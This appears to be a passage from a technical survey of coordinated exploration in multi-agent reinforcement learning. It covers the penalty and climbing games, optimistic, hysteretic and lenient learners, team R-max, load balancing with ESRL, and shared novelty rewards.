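A smaller penalty reverses the preference. The corner actions average (10 + k)/3, which equals the safe action's average of 2/3 when k = −8, so for any k above −8 they look better than the safe action even against a random partner. In practice the change is gradual, because each agent sees only a limited sample of its partner's choices, which may by chance make the corner actions look better or worse than they are.

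The climbing game has a single best outcome, worth 11, and the agents take a longer route to the wrong one.

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a random partner, A's three actions average −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, and B's average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore begin with their third action and receive 5. Once A plays a2 most of the time, B does better with b1, which gives a reward of 6. Once B plays b1 most of the time, A does better with a1, which gives 7. The agents then stay at a1 and b1. If B mixed b0 and b1, a0 would become A's best choice only when B played b0 at least about 77% of the time, and B has no reason to do so.

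Each step up also requires the partner to explore rarely. Suppose A prefers a2 but picks a random action with probability ε. B then values b1 at 6 − 11.7ε and b2 at 5 − 3.3ε, so it switches to b1 only when ε is below 0.12. A later switches from a2 to a1 only if B's ε is below 0.08.

The convergence theorem that Claus and Boutilier stated requires exploration to die out, because otherwise a partner's random moves could permanently hide a better reply or knock the agents out of an equilibrium they had reached. If the learning rates shrink suitably, the agents never entirely stop trying any action, and the probability of an exploratory choice falls to zero, then the probability that the agents play an equilibrium approaches 1. This holds for both independent and joint-action learners.

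The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach, and the outcomes worth 2 in the penalty game and 7 in the climbing game are both equilibria. Convergence can also be very slow, because agents test alternatives less often as exploration fades. A joint-action learner that has watched its partner play one action a thousand times needs a lot of contrary evidence before it expects anything else.

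Joint-action learners in the penalty game do know, however, that the corners pay 10. Claus and Boutilier tried three ways to make use of this, each of which changes the value that goes into the Boltzmann formula:

- Optimistic Boltzmann gives an action the best payoff it could bring if the partner matched it.
- Weighted optimistic Boltzmann multiplies that payoff by the estimated probability that the partner will match it.
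- The combined strategy takes a weighted average of the best payoff and the ordinary expected payoff, with equal weights in the experiment.

They compared these three heuristics with ordinary Boltzmann exploration at k = −10. Ordinary exploration sometimes ended at a reward of 10 and sometimes at 2. The optimistic heuristic did badly because it rates both corner actions at 10 and gives the agents no way to coordinate on one. Two agents that choose between the corners at random average (10 − 10)/2 = 0. The weighted heuristic reached 10 every time, since even a slight preference by A for a0 makes b0 more attractive to B. The combined strategy also reached 10 every time, and it lost less reward while learning. Claus and Boutilier called these experiments preliminary, and all three heuristics require agents to see each other's actions.

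### Noise from other agents' exploration

The two games exposed two faults in independent learners. One is that an agent averages over its partner's random actions, so an action that is excellent when the partner chooses the right match looks poor. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this relative overgeneralisation. They note that it requires at least three actions per agent, and suggest that researchers may have overlooked it because their test problems were so small.

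The other fault is alter-exploration, the disturbance from a partner's exploratory actions. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, gave it that name and measured its source by the probability that at least one of n agents explores at a given step:

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1 this is 0.19 for two agents, 0.41 for five and 0.65 for ten. An independent learner can't tell a partner's exploratory slip from a real change of policy. If it adapts to the slip, its own change disturbs the others in turn, and the team may lose a good policy that it had already found. Wei and Luke recorded such a loss in a noisy version of the climbing game. After about 2,000 rounds both agents rated the best action highest, but they were still exploring, and from about round 2,500 they abandoned it for the joint action worth 5. (Researchers took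 the problem up again in the 2020s, with larger teams.)

Less exploration reduces both faults, but the reduction must be timed carefully. Matignon and colleagues let independent Q-learners play the penalty game for 3,000 rounds with k = −100. The Boltzmann temperature started at 5,000, and the learners multiplied it by a fixed factor after every round.

| Factor per round | Trials that found a corner worth 10 |
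|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 62% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 97% |
| 0.998 | 73% |

The temperature drops below 1 within about 80 rounds with a factor of 0.9, but is still about 12 at the end with 0.998. Q-learners can therefore sometimes succeed despite a penalty of −100, but someone has to find the right schedule by trial and error. In the climbing game, even the best schedule found led to the payoff of 11 in only 16% of trials. In a noisy penalty game for larger teams, tuned Q-learners succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents, but in only 6% with four and 10% with five.

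### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learning

An independent learner can protect itself by ignoring bad results, on the assumption that a partner's exploration caused them. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a learner that raises an estimate when a result is better than expected and never lowers it:

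Q(s, a) ← max( Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) )

In the penalty game, one success fixes the value of a0 at 10, however many penalties follow. The two corners then tie, so the method adds a rule that an agent changes its policy only when another action becomes strictly better than its current one. Both agents therefore stay with the first good corner they reach together.

In a cooperative environment without randomness this optimistic learner finds an optimal policy, and its partners' exploration cannot undo what it has learned. It is also cheap. Seven agents with six actions each need 42 values per state if each agent records only its own actions, while a table of joint actions needs 6⁷, or 279,936. (Exploring selfish reinforcement learning, another method of the period for agents that cannot see each other's actions, searches the joint actions in phases.)

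Noise misleads optimistic learners. One variant of the climbing game replaces the payoff of 7 with either 14 or 0, with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic learner values that outcome at 14 and prefers it to the 11. Matignon and colleagues found a similar problem in a larger environment, where two predators chased a prey on a 10-by-10 grid. Moves often went astray, and predators received a penalty of 50 for colliding or attacking without support. In the last 1,000 trials, the optimistic learners incurred 6,109 penalties, compared with 2,325 for ordinary Q-learners. They still caught more prey than the ordinary learners, about 25 per trial, but a less optimistic method caught about 40.

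That method was hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues had introduced in 2007. It lowers estimates too, but more slowly than it raises them, with a learning rate α for good news and a smaller rate β for bad news. The right ratio is hard to choose. Suppose the partner has settled on the action that pays 14 or 0. The estimate Q stops drifting when its rises and falls balance,

α(14 − Q) = βQ

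If β is a tenth of α, that happens at 12.7, which is more than 11. The learner avoids the error only if β is above 27% of α. But while B is acting at random, A will rate a0 above a2 only if β is below 14% of α, so no fixed ratio meets both conditions. The method can still work because B does not act at random for long. It found the best joint action in 82% of Matignon and colleagues' trials with this game.

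Lenient learning resolves the conflict by changing the degree of optimism over time. Early on, bad results mostly reflect partners who are still exploring, so the learner overlooks them. Later they are more likely to reflect the game itself. Wei and Luke's version keeps a temperature T for each action, starting at 50 and falling by 0.5% every time the agent takes that action. The learner always accepts a result at least as good as its estimate, and accepts a worse one with probability

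1 − exp(−1/θT)

where the designer sets θ. With θ = 1 the learner accepts 2% of bad results at first, 39% after about 640 uses of the action and 95% after 1,000. It also stops exploring altogether once its average temperature falls below 2, which reduces the risk that continued exploration will destroy a good policy.

Wei and Luke tuned each method separately for three versions of the climbing game and ran it 10,000 times. The table gives the share of runs that ended at the best joint action.

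| Learner | No noise | One noisy payoff | All payoffs noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Optimistic | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Lenient | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Lenient learners are slower to learn than greedier ones, and they do badly if their initial estimates are too high, because they then reject nearly everything they see. Wei and Luke also tuned theirs using knowledge that a learner may not have. They set θ to 10 million in the game without noise, which makes the learner almost purely optimistic, and to 10 in the game where every payoff was noisy.

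### When the search costs more than it brings

All these repairs are designed to reach the best equilibrium, however much reward the team loses during the search. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003) argued in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that agents should weigh that loss against the benefit. Suppose both agents in the penalty game have settled on the safe action, and A starts playing a0 in the hope that B will follow. Until B does, the team gets 0 per round instead of 2. With a discount factor of 0.95, a steady 2 is worth 40 and a steady 10 is worth 200, so the attempt is worthwhile if B follows after at most 31 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.75, B must follow after at most five. These figures leave out the penalties the team will suffer if B tries the other corner first.

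Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the games it might be playing and another over the strategies its partner might be using. Together these make up its belief b, and the value of an action is

Q(a, b) = E[ r + γV(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief after the agent has seen the result, V(b′) is the value of the best action under that belief, and the average E runs over the partner's possible actions and their results. As in Carmel and Markovitch's lookahead, an action can thus be worth taking for what it reveals about the partner, and here also for what it reveals about the payoffs.

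Solving this equation exactly is infeasible, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier used approximations. One looks a single step ahead. Another draws five games from the agent's beliefs, solves each, and adds to every action's average value the average gain from learning its true value. Suppose a safe action is worth 2 in all five games, while a risky one is worth 10 in one game and −2.5 in the other four, for an average of 0. Learning that the risky action is worth 10 would gain the agent 8 over the safe action. This happens in one game out of five, so the agent adds 1.6 to the risky action's average. The total is less than 2, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the risky action were worth 10 in two of the five games and still averaged 0, its total would be 3.2 and the agent would try it.

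In a noisy penalty game with k = −20 and a discount factor of 0.95, the optimistic heuristics reached a corner worth 10 in nearly all of 30 runs. The sampling method reached one in 25 runs and the one-step lookahead in only 14, but both earned clearly more discounted reward because they incurred fewer penalties. With k = −100, Bayesian agents that knew the range of possible payoffs settled for a payoff of 2 in most runs and still earned more than the others.

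Chalkiadakis and Boutilier also tried a chain of five states. Two agents who both choose action a at every step eventually receive a reward of 10 in the last state, while choosing b together gives them 2 immediately and sends them back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, the sampling method learned to go to the last state in 7 of 30 runs. WoLF-PHC, an independent learner that changes its policy faster when it is doing badly, rarely even reached it.

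The experiments tested only part of the idea. Each agent assumed that its partner would keep choosing actions in the same proportions as before. It could learn those proportions, but it could not predict that playing a0 repeatedly would draw the partner toward b0. The general equation allows for such predictions, but Chalkiadakis and Boutilier left the partner models they require to future work.

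### A team that explores as one agent

A team with a shared reward can also behave like a single agent whose actions are the joint actions, provided every member can work out what that agent would do. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003), in *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently*, showed how to do this without any messages. They built on R-max, their optimistic algorithm for a single learner (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002, *R-MAX*). An R-max agent keeps a model of its environment that initially assigns the highest possible reward to every action in every state. It always follows the best policy according to that model and never acts at random. When it has tried an action in a state a set number of times, K, it replaces the initial assumption with what it has observed and plans again.

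In the team version, each agent runs its own copy of R-max over joint actions. The copies start with the same model, and every agent sees the state and the shared reward, so they all arrive at the same plan. If the planned joint action is (3, 4), the first agent takes its third action and the second takes its fourth. Both then record the same result under (3, 4), so their models remain identical. When several joint actions look equally good, the agents break the tie using an agreed order. They do not need to see each other's actions, since each can calculate what the others will do. If they have not agreed who counts as first but can see each other's actions, each can pick an action at random, and the agent whose action has the lower number counts as first.

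This removes both faults of the independent learners. No agent averages over a partner's random actions, because partners take none, and no agent explores while the others exploit. In the penalty game without noise, the team needs at most nine rounds to try every joint action and receives the penalty at most twice.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with high probability, such a team comes close to the best possible average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the game. The proof assumes that the team can get from any state to any other, so no early mistake does permanent harm. Chakraborty and Stone later excluded opponents such as grim trigger for the same reason.

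This was coordinated exploration over states. The team plans a route through familiar states to one where it still has something to learn, and every member knows its part. But the experiments that followed used very small environments, and 16 years after the method appeared, Iqbal and Sha wrote that the earlier studies they knew of had not addressed coordinated exploration in large state spaces.

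The main comparisons are in Bab and Brafman's *An Experimental Study of Different Approaches to Reinforcement Learning* (2004) and their longer study, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games* (2008). In one game, two agents on a small grid earn a team reward when both are in their own goal cells. The game has 71 states, and the fastest plans take four steps. Bab and Brafman tested several versions of FriendQ that differed in what the agents coordinated. FriendQ is a form of Q-learning over joint actions in which all agents see everything and keep identical tables.

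| What the agents coordinated | Trials out of 100 that found a four-step plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 |
| Which of several equally good joint actions to play | 49 |
| When to explore, but not what to try | 47 |
| When to explore and what to try | 100 |

The agents in the last row explored at fixed intervals, each time choosing the joint action they had tried least. Agreeing only on when to explore did not help. R-max also succeeded in every trial and was earning the best possible reward within the first million rounds, while the least-tried rule, with its standard schedule, took about seven million to find the four-step plan.

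Coordinated exploration mattered even more in a second game, where two agents had to push or pull an object too heavy for one to move alone. Moving it to the near corner took three steps and earned a reward of 27, or 9 per step. Moving it to the far corner took eight steps and earned 80, or 10 per step. R-max and the version of FriendQ with fully coordinated exploration each found the better plan in all 100 trials, while four methods without coordinated exploration found it once in 400 trials.

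The agents usually reached the near corner first, by chance, and after that they could discover the far one only by exploring at the same time. Standard exploration schedules make this very rare. A single agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring. If two agents do so independently, they both explore at step t with probability 1/t². These probabilities sum to about 1.6 over all steps, so the agents can expect to explore together fewer than twice, however long they play.

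R-max was not the best method in every game. In a third game, agents could earn the highest reward almost anywhere on the grid by moving next to each other. Without noise, most of the other methods learned this faster, because R-max explored the whole grid first. R-max also depends on teammates that run the same algorithm. When Bab and Brafman paired it with a different learner, the team did much worse than a pair made up of the other two kinds of learner, because the partner did not carry out its part of the joint plan.

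The larger obstacle is the size of the table. The game with 71 states has 25 joint actions, so R-max must fill in 1,775 entries, and with K = 50 that takes almost 89,000 visits. Four agents on a grid of 100 cells, with five actions each, have 100 million joint positions and 625 joint actions, which makes 62.5 billion entries and more than three trillion visits. The running time is provably polynomial in the size of the game, but that size is exponential in the number of agents. R-max also has to solve the whole model again whenever it learns a new entry. Bab and Brafman tested teams of up to five, but only on a row of five cells, and the 2004 study excluded state spaces too large to explore within the agents' lifetime.

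Much of that table is unnecessary when the agents hardly affect each other. Suppose one robot finds a corridor blocked while its teammate is in the kitchen. R-max records this only for the joint state "corridor and kitchen". When the teammate moves to the hall, the joint state is new, so the team has to test the same corridor again.

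## 1995 to 2007: load balancing and the search over joint actions

Load balancing means distributing jobs among machines so that some don't sit idle while others are overloaded. In the 1990s it was a practical test for learning agents, and it involved far more of them than the two-player penalty game. A hundred agents choosing among five machines have 5¹⁰⁰ joint actions, a number with 70 digits. That is too many to store in a table, so each agent has to learn from its own experience.

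The agents still depend on each other, because the best machine for a job depends on where the other jobs run. Suppose two machines can do 40 and 20 units of work per second, and each divides its capacity equally among its current jobs. If 30 jobs all run on the faster machine, each gets about 1.3 units per second, and any one of them would get 20 by moving to the empty machine. If 20 jobs run on the faster machine and 10 on the slower, every job gets 2 units per second and none would gain by moving. The agents therefore need to spread out, unlike agents in the penalty game, who need to make matching choices.

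### Learning from finished jobs

Schaerf, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *Adaptive Load Balancing*, studied how well agents can spread out without communicating. In their model, an idle agent receives a new job with a certain probability each second, sends it to a machine at once and waits for it to finish. The agent doesn't know how fast the machines are, how busy they are or what the other agents are doing. When the job ends, the agent knows only which machine it used, the size of the job and how long the job took. It divides the duration by the size to get T, the time per unit of work, and updates its estimate for machine R:

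e(R) ← W T + (1 − W) e(R)

The weight W is w + (1 − w)/N(R), where w is a constant between 0 and 1 and N(R) is the number of jobs the agent has completed on that machine. The first result therefore counts in full, and after many jobs the weight of a new result falls to nearly w. For its next job, the agent picks machine R with probability

p(R) = e(R)⁻ⁿ / Σ e(R′)⁻ⁿ

where the sum runs over all machines. The exponent n controls exploration. If there are two machines and one has taken twice as long per unit as the other, the agent still picks the slower one 20% of the time with n = 2, 6% of the time with n = 4 and about once in a million choices with n = 20.

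Claus and Boutilier's convergence theorem required exploration to die out, but here agents should keep exploring because the load changes. Schaerf and colleagues give the example of two machines, one twice as fast as the other. When there is little work, nearly all agents use the faster machine. As the load rises, that machine becomes crowded and some agents move to the slower one. When the load falls, these agents see the slower machine improve, but their estimates for the faster one still date from when it was crowded. An agent that always picks the machine with the better estimate will stay on the slower one, even though the faster one would now serve it much better. Occasional random choices are enough to reveal the change.

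In the main experiments, 100 agents shared five machines with capacities of 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 units per second, and each job took between 50 and 150 units of work. As a benchmark, Schaerf and colleagues assigned each agent permanently to one machine and looked for the best split, which depends heavily on the load.

| Chance that an idle agent gets a job, per second | Best fixed split of the agents | Seconds per 1,000 units of work |
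|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 38.9 |
| 0.3% | 66, 16, 16, 1, 1 | 60.8 |
| 1% | 40, 20, 20, 10, 10 | 196.9 |

When the load switched at random among these three levels, the best fixed split took 69.2 seconds per 1,000 units. Learners with suitable values of n and w did better. They beat the best fixed split by a wide margin when the machines' capacities also changed from day to day, which raised its time to 118.6 seconds. However, the two settings had to match. Agents that explored more also had to give more weight to recent results, because discovering that a machine has become faster is of little use if the estimate hardly changes.

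### Who does the exploring

So far all the agents had used the same settings. Schaerf and colleagues next divided them into two groups of 50, one with n = 4 and one with a higher n, which made it explore less. When the second group's n was between 4 and 6, it generally did better than the first, even though a population of only such agents did worse than one where every agent had n = 4. The agents that explored more kept trying to leave crowded machines, which reduced the load there for everyone else. At n = 7 or more, the second group's agents were so slow to move that they got in each other's way.

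A small minority can take much more advantage of the others. In the next experiments, 90 agents learned with n = 4 and w = 0.3 while the other 10 followed a different rule.

| Rule of the ten | Seconds per 1,000 units, the ten | Seconds per 1,000 units, the other 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always use the machine with the best estimate (n = 20) | 59.7 | 65.2 |
| Always use the fastest machine | 55.8 | 65.5 |
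| Ask all machines for their current load and use the least busy | 47.2 | 62.3 |

Each agent therefore does best by leaving exploration to the others, but if they all do so, they all lose. Schaerf and colleagues compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents that asked for the current load did not exploit the others in this way, because they avoided crowded machines, and the other 90 agents did better than they would have in a population of learners only.

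Schaerf and colleagues also let agents share what they had learned. They put the agents in groups of 2, 5 or 20, and each agent chose its machine using the average of its group's estimates. With settings that suited agents that did not communicate, sharing made the results worse. With better settings, the groups did only as well as agents on their own. One reason is that an average over many agents changes slowly, so the group notices changes late. The other is that agents who agree on which machine is best all send their jobs there and overload it. Agents on their own have different and partly mistaken estimates, so their jobs are spread across more machines.

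As in the four-rooms example, agents that pool their knowledge still haven't decided which of them goes where. In load balancing, a second agent's visit to the same resource is worse than redundant, because it slows the first agent's job.

Sharing estimates did help the agents that shared them, at the expense of the rest. When one group of 20 shared its estimates and the other 80 agents did not, the group needed 63.1 seconds per 1,000 units and the others 65.3. When the 80 explored less, with n = 10, the times were 60.0 and 68.4 seconds. These results don't count against communication in general, since a population in which every agent checked the machines' current load needed only 48.1 seconds. Each new job changes the load that the next agent sees, a correction that averages of past experience lack.

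Nine years later, *Resource allocation in the grid using reinforcement learning* (Galstyan and Czajkowski, 2004) applied a similar design to a simplified computing grid, a large pool of shared computers. Many different agents sent jobs to the pool without communicating, and each learned only from completion times. The experiments suggested that learning could improve the allocation. As in the earlier study, the agents had no common plan for what to try.

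### Searching by dropping actions

Katja Verbeeck, Ann Nowé and their colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel gave independent learners such a plan. In exploring selfish reinforcement learning, or ESRL, each agent knows only its own actions and rewards, and the agents search the joint actions by dropping some of their own for a while. Verbeeck, Nowé and Peeters set out the procedure in a paper for AISB's *Fourth Symposium on Adaptive Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), a meeting of a British society for artificial intelligence. For agents with a shared reward it runs as follows:

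1. Each agent learns by itself, ignoring the others, until all of them have settled on a joint action.
2. Each agent notes the average reward it received there. If this is the best it has seen for its own action, it stores the number.
3. Each agent drops the action it settled on and starts again with random preferences among the rest.
4. When an agent has only two actions left at the end of a phase, it restores its full set instead of dropping another.
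5. After enough phases, the agents stop exploring and play the best joint action they found.

The learner inside each phase is a learning automaton, which keeps a probability for every action instead of an estimated value. It treats the reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the chance that the action counts as a success. After a success with action a,

p(a) ← p(a) + α(1 − p(a))

and the probabilities of all other actions shrink by the fraction α. After a failure nothing changes. With three equally likely actions and α = 0.05, one success raises an action's probability from 33.3% to 36.7%. When all agents share one reward and use a suitably small α, they settle on a Nash equilibrium, but their starting probabilities determine which one.

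In the penalty game with k = −10, the rescaled rewards are 1 for a good corner, 0.6 for the safe outcome, 0.5 for an outcome worth 0 and 0 for a penalty. Against a partner that acts at random, the safe action succeeds 53% of the time and each corner action 50%. Suppose the agents settle on the safe pair. Both store a reward of 2 for their middle action and then drop it, which leaves this game:

| | A plays a0 | A plays a2 |
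|---|---|---|
| **B plays b0** | 10 | −10 |
| **B plays b2** | −10 | 10 |

An action now succeeds only when the other agent makes the matching choice, so even a slight preference for one corner grows stronger. The agents settle there, record the reward of 10, and later choose that corner over the reward of 2. If they found both corners in different phases, the rewards are equal, and they need a shared rule for choosing, such as keeping the corner they found first.

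The search reduces the agents' reward because they can no longer choose the safe action. At the start of the second phase they match about half the time, so with k = −100 their reward averages −45 until they settle. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's agents would weigh this loss before starting the search, but ESRL agents search regardless, on the assumption that they will have plenty of time to use what they find.

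In the climbing game, dropping an action has the opposite effect. After the agents settle on the outcome worth 7, both drop their middle action, which removes the two penalties of −30. The four remaining joint actions are worth 11, 0, 0 and 5. Against a random partner, the action that can lead to 11 now averages 5.5, up from −6.3 in the full game, and the other action averages 2.5. The outcome worth 5 is still an equilibrium, but the agents are now more likely to find the one worth 11.

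With two agents, dropping actions can never remove the best outcome before the agents have found it. If (a1, b0) were better than (a1, b1), B could gain by switching to b0 alone, so (a1, b1) would not be an equilibrium. The equilibrium they drop therefore shares no action with any better outcome. This argument fails with three agents, because the best outcome may require two of them to change actions while the third keeps its own. If the third agent drops that action, the agents cannot reach the best outcome until the action is restored. This is one reason the method restores all actions and starts again from random preferences.

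### What ESRL guarantees

*Exploring selfish reinforcement learning in repeated games with stochastic rewards* (Verbeeck, Nowé, Parent and colleagues, 2007) reports that agents using the method can find the best joint action without communicating when they share one reward, even if rewards are noisy. The AISB paper reports a proof that they do so in the long run. The search can still be long, because random restarts may lead the agents to the same equilibrium several times.

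Coordinating without communication also assumes that all agents change phases at the same moment. The AISB version ensures this by fixing the length of a phase in advance. Agents that judge for themselves whether they have settled need a way to agree that everyone is ready to change phases. *A reinforcement learning approach to coordinate exploration with limited communication* (Rodríguez, Vrancx and colleagues, 2016) allows a small amount of communication for this purpose.

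Rodríguez and colleagues also extended ESRL to actions that can take any value in a range, such as the water level that a reservoir should keep. Each agent drops the whole interval of values that led it to the same solution, because if it dropped only a single value, the agents could settle right next to it. The agent estimates this interval when its actions and rewards vary together most strongly, which happens as the agents begin to converge on a solution.

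In one two-agent game, the best outcome lay in a very narrow region. Ordinary learners found it in none of 50 trials, and those that dropped intervals found it in 34, always in the third or fourth phase. On 50 randomly generated two-agent games, dropping intervals reduced the average gap to the best possible reward from 0.085 to 0.037. Rodríguez and colleagues also simulated two connected reservoirs with two equally good solutions, in each of which one reservoir stores most of the water and the other stays low. The agents always found one solution in the first phase and the other in the second. The method can still fail, because a dropped interval that is too wide can contain a better solution, and one that is too narrow may leave part of the old solution in place.

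### Taking turns when interests conflict

The idea of dropping actions in phases began with games in which the agents want different outcomes. Nowé, Parent and Verbeeck (2001), in *Social Agents Playing a Periodical Policy*, pointed out that always playing the same equilibrium is often unfair in such games. For example, two agents may each choose between a fast and a slow machine. If they choose different machines, the agent on the fast one gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they choose the same machine, both get 0. The game has two equilibria without randomisation, and each agent prefers the one where it has the fast machine. In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random, taking the fast machine with probability 2/3, but each averages only 2/3 per round.

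Under a periodical policy, the agents take turns. If A has settled on the fast machine and is ahead, it drops that action for a while and has to use the slow machine. B then learns to use the fast one, and they switch again later. Over equal periods, each averages 1.5 per round. The agents occasionally need to tell each other how much they have earned, so that the one ahead knows when to step aside, but they don't need to report their individual actions. For games of this kind, Verbeeck and colleagues (2007) describe the result as a fair periodical policy learned with limited communication. They also combined the two versions into one algorithm for agents that don't know in advance whether their interests conflict.

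In both versions, agents leave an equilibrium, but for different reasons. With a shared reward, they leave to find out whether a better one exists, which is exploration. In the example with two machines, both equilibria may be well known, and the agents leave one to share the advantage of the fast machine. Fairness also requires the better-off agent to follow the rule, because an agent like Schaerf and colleagues' parasites could keep the fast machine.

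### Balancing parallel applications

The Brussels researchers tested ESRL on the kind of problem that Schaerf and colleagues had simulated. Parent, Verbeeck and colleagues (2004) used it to balance the load in parallel applications, which divide a large calculation among several machines. The applications moved large amounts of data, which heavily loaded the connections between machines, and ran on networks with differing hardware. The researchers treated each application as a coordination game with a single state. The usual alternative was job farming, in which a central process hands out pieces of work to machines as they become free. According to the abstract, ESRL improved on job farming while adding little computation and communication.

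In *Coordinated exploration in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Verbeeck, Nowé and Tuyls (2005) presented load balancing as a practical application of multi-agent learning. Verbeeck and colleagues (2007) included adaptive balancing of parallel applications as a real-life experiment. An advantage over job farming is evidence that the method can be useful outside matrix games, but it does not isolate the benefit of coordinated exploration, because job farming involves no learning. Isolating that benefit would require comparing ESRL with the same learning automata without the rule for dropping actions.

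### From one decision to a sequence

The AISB paper includes that comparison for small artificial tasks with two successive decisions. In one, the first agent either takes a safe reward of 5 or enters a second stage, where both agents receive 10 if their actions match and −10 if they differ. After rescaling, the safe reward is 0.75 and the best reward is 1. Learning automata without the dropping rule averaged about 0.8 over 100 runs, so most runs ended with the safe reward. Agents that dropped actions found a best path in all 20 runs.

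Each agent can now drop actions in two ways. In the "breadth-first" version, it drops its first action and everything that could follow it. In the "depth-first" version, it drops only the last action on the path. With three agents, three actions and two stages, each agent has nine sequences of actions, so the team has 9³ = 729 joint paths. Dropping a first action leaves each agent six sequences and the team 216 joint paths, while dropping a last action leaves eight sequences and 512 joint paths.

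Nine of the 729 paths were optimal. In ten runs of 120,000 rounds each, breadth-first dropping led to an optimal path eight times and depth-first dropping four times. Ten runs are too few to show which is better in general. Breadth-first dropping is faster, but in a smaller game with four optimal paths, agents using it found two and then had only inferior paths left until they restored their actions. Depth-first agents found all four in successive phases. Verbeeck, Nowe and colleagues (2005) later brought together the results for single decisions and for such trees.

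ESRL is coordinated exploration in the full sense, because all agents change what they try at the same time and for the same purpose. But they must stay synchronized. If one agent drops an action while the others are still learning, the others' averages for that phase mix rewards from two different games. This becomes harder to avoid as the team grows and its members converge at different speeds.

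The larger limit for tasks with many states is that Verbeeck, Nowé and Peeters assumed the states form a tree, in which no path returns to an earlier state and no two paths meet. On a map, paths often meet. There are 184,756 shortest routes to a cell ten columns across and ten rows up, and a tree represents that cell as 184,756 different states. ESRL records the best reward for actions but does not count visits to states, so an agent that reaches the cell by a second route cannot tell that the team has already been there.

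## 2016 to 2020: novelty rewards that count what teammates have seen

An agent that records its visits to states can head for places it has never been, which ESRL's agents could not do. From 2016 on, researchers working with single agents made such records practical in large environments. They often tested agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb down ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. A well-known deep Q-learning program of 2015, which explored by occasionally acting at random, scored nothing in it. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues added a novelty reward based on pseudo-counts, and their agent reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Without the reward, the same agent reached two. Novelty rewards based on prediction errors and on random network distillation followed within three years.

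Schäfer (2019), in *Curiosity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied such rewards to multiple agents by adding curiosity bonuses to independent Q-learners and to a more recent method. Schäfer tested both on cooperative and competitive tasks, including versions with sparse rewards and partial observability.

Giving each team member its own novelty reward has another drawback besides redundant exploration. In *Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), independent Q-learners with a novelty reward learned faster, but the reward was so unreliable that it kept them from finding the optimal policy. A novelty reward is only an estimate, and unlike a task reward, it shrinks as the agents keep earning it. The paper therefore adds an extra agent that shares control during training and alone receives the novelty reward. This agent can use the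 whole team's information because it is discarded after training. It steers the team towards unfamiliar states, and the ordinary agents learn from what happens there without the novelty reward, which is possible because Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose. This keeps the unreliable reward from distorting the final policies, but the designer must still decide what should count as novel for a team.

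### The claim of 2019

Iqbal and Sha took up that question in a paper first posted in May 2019. There was a great deal of research on exploration and on multi-agent learning, but they wrote that "relatively little work has been done at the intersection of both". They named three earlier works but set them aside because none dealt with several agents coordinating their exploration of a large state space. Carmel and Markovitch had explored an opponent's strategy, the Brussels researchers had searched joint actions in load balancing, and Jaques and colleagues (2018) had rewarded agents for actions that strongly affect what other agents do.

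The final version of the paper leaves out the sentence and no longer cites Carmel and Markovitch or the Brussels work. It repeats the objection to Jaques and colleagues and extends it to Agogino and Tumer's 2008 study of ways to evaluate reward functions for several agents. It also discusses newer work, including rewards for influencing what teammates experience. Neither version mentions Brafman and Tennenholtz's team version of R-max, which did coordinate exploration over small state spaces.

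### Whose novelty counts

In Iqbal and Sha's framework, each agent i has a novelty function fᵢ, which is high for observations unlike those the agent has had before. It can be a visit count or a learned measure such as random network distillation. When agent i makes an observation oᵢ, the method applies every agent's function to it, which gives a list of n numbers:

f₁(oᵢ), f₂(oᵢ), …, fₙ(oᵢ)

The list records how novel agent i's observation is to each member of the team. A function gᵢ combines these values into a single novelty reward for agent i. The agents must share an observation space, because otherwise one agent's novelty function could not score another agent's observations.

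Iqbal and Sha propose two conditions for gᵢ. The first is monotonicity:

∂gᵢ/∂fⱼ ≥ 0 for all i and j

A place that becomes more familiar to any agent should not become more rewarding for agent i. The second is inner-directedness, which requires gᵢ to approach zero as fᵢ(oᵢ) does. Once an agent knows a place thoroughly, it should get almost no novelty reward for returning, even if the place is still new to its teammates.

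Inner-directedness rules out averaging the agents' novelty values, the most obvious way to combine them. With novelty defined as 1/N^0.7, if agent A has visited a cell 100 times and agent B only once, the average is 0.52. However often A returns, the reward will never fall below 0.5 as long as B stays away. Iqbal and Sha tried the average in the first version of their paper, and the videos they published with it show two agents that each keep visiting the same nearby cells and hardly explore at all.

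### Five rewards

The final paper compares five rewards. In these formulas, μ(oᵢ) is the average of the n novelty values.

- Independent: fᵢ(oᵢ), the ordinary single-agent reward.
- Minimum: the smallest of f₁(oᵢ), …, fₙ(oᵢ).
- Covering: fᵢ(oᵢ) if it is greater than μ(oᵢ), otherwise 0.
- Burrowing: fᵢ(oᵢ) if it is less than μ(oᵢ), otherwise 0.
- Leader-follower: the burrowing reward for the first agent and the covering reward for all the others.

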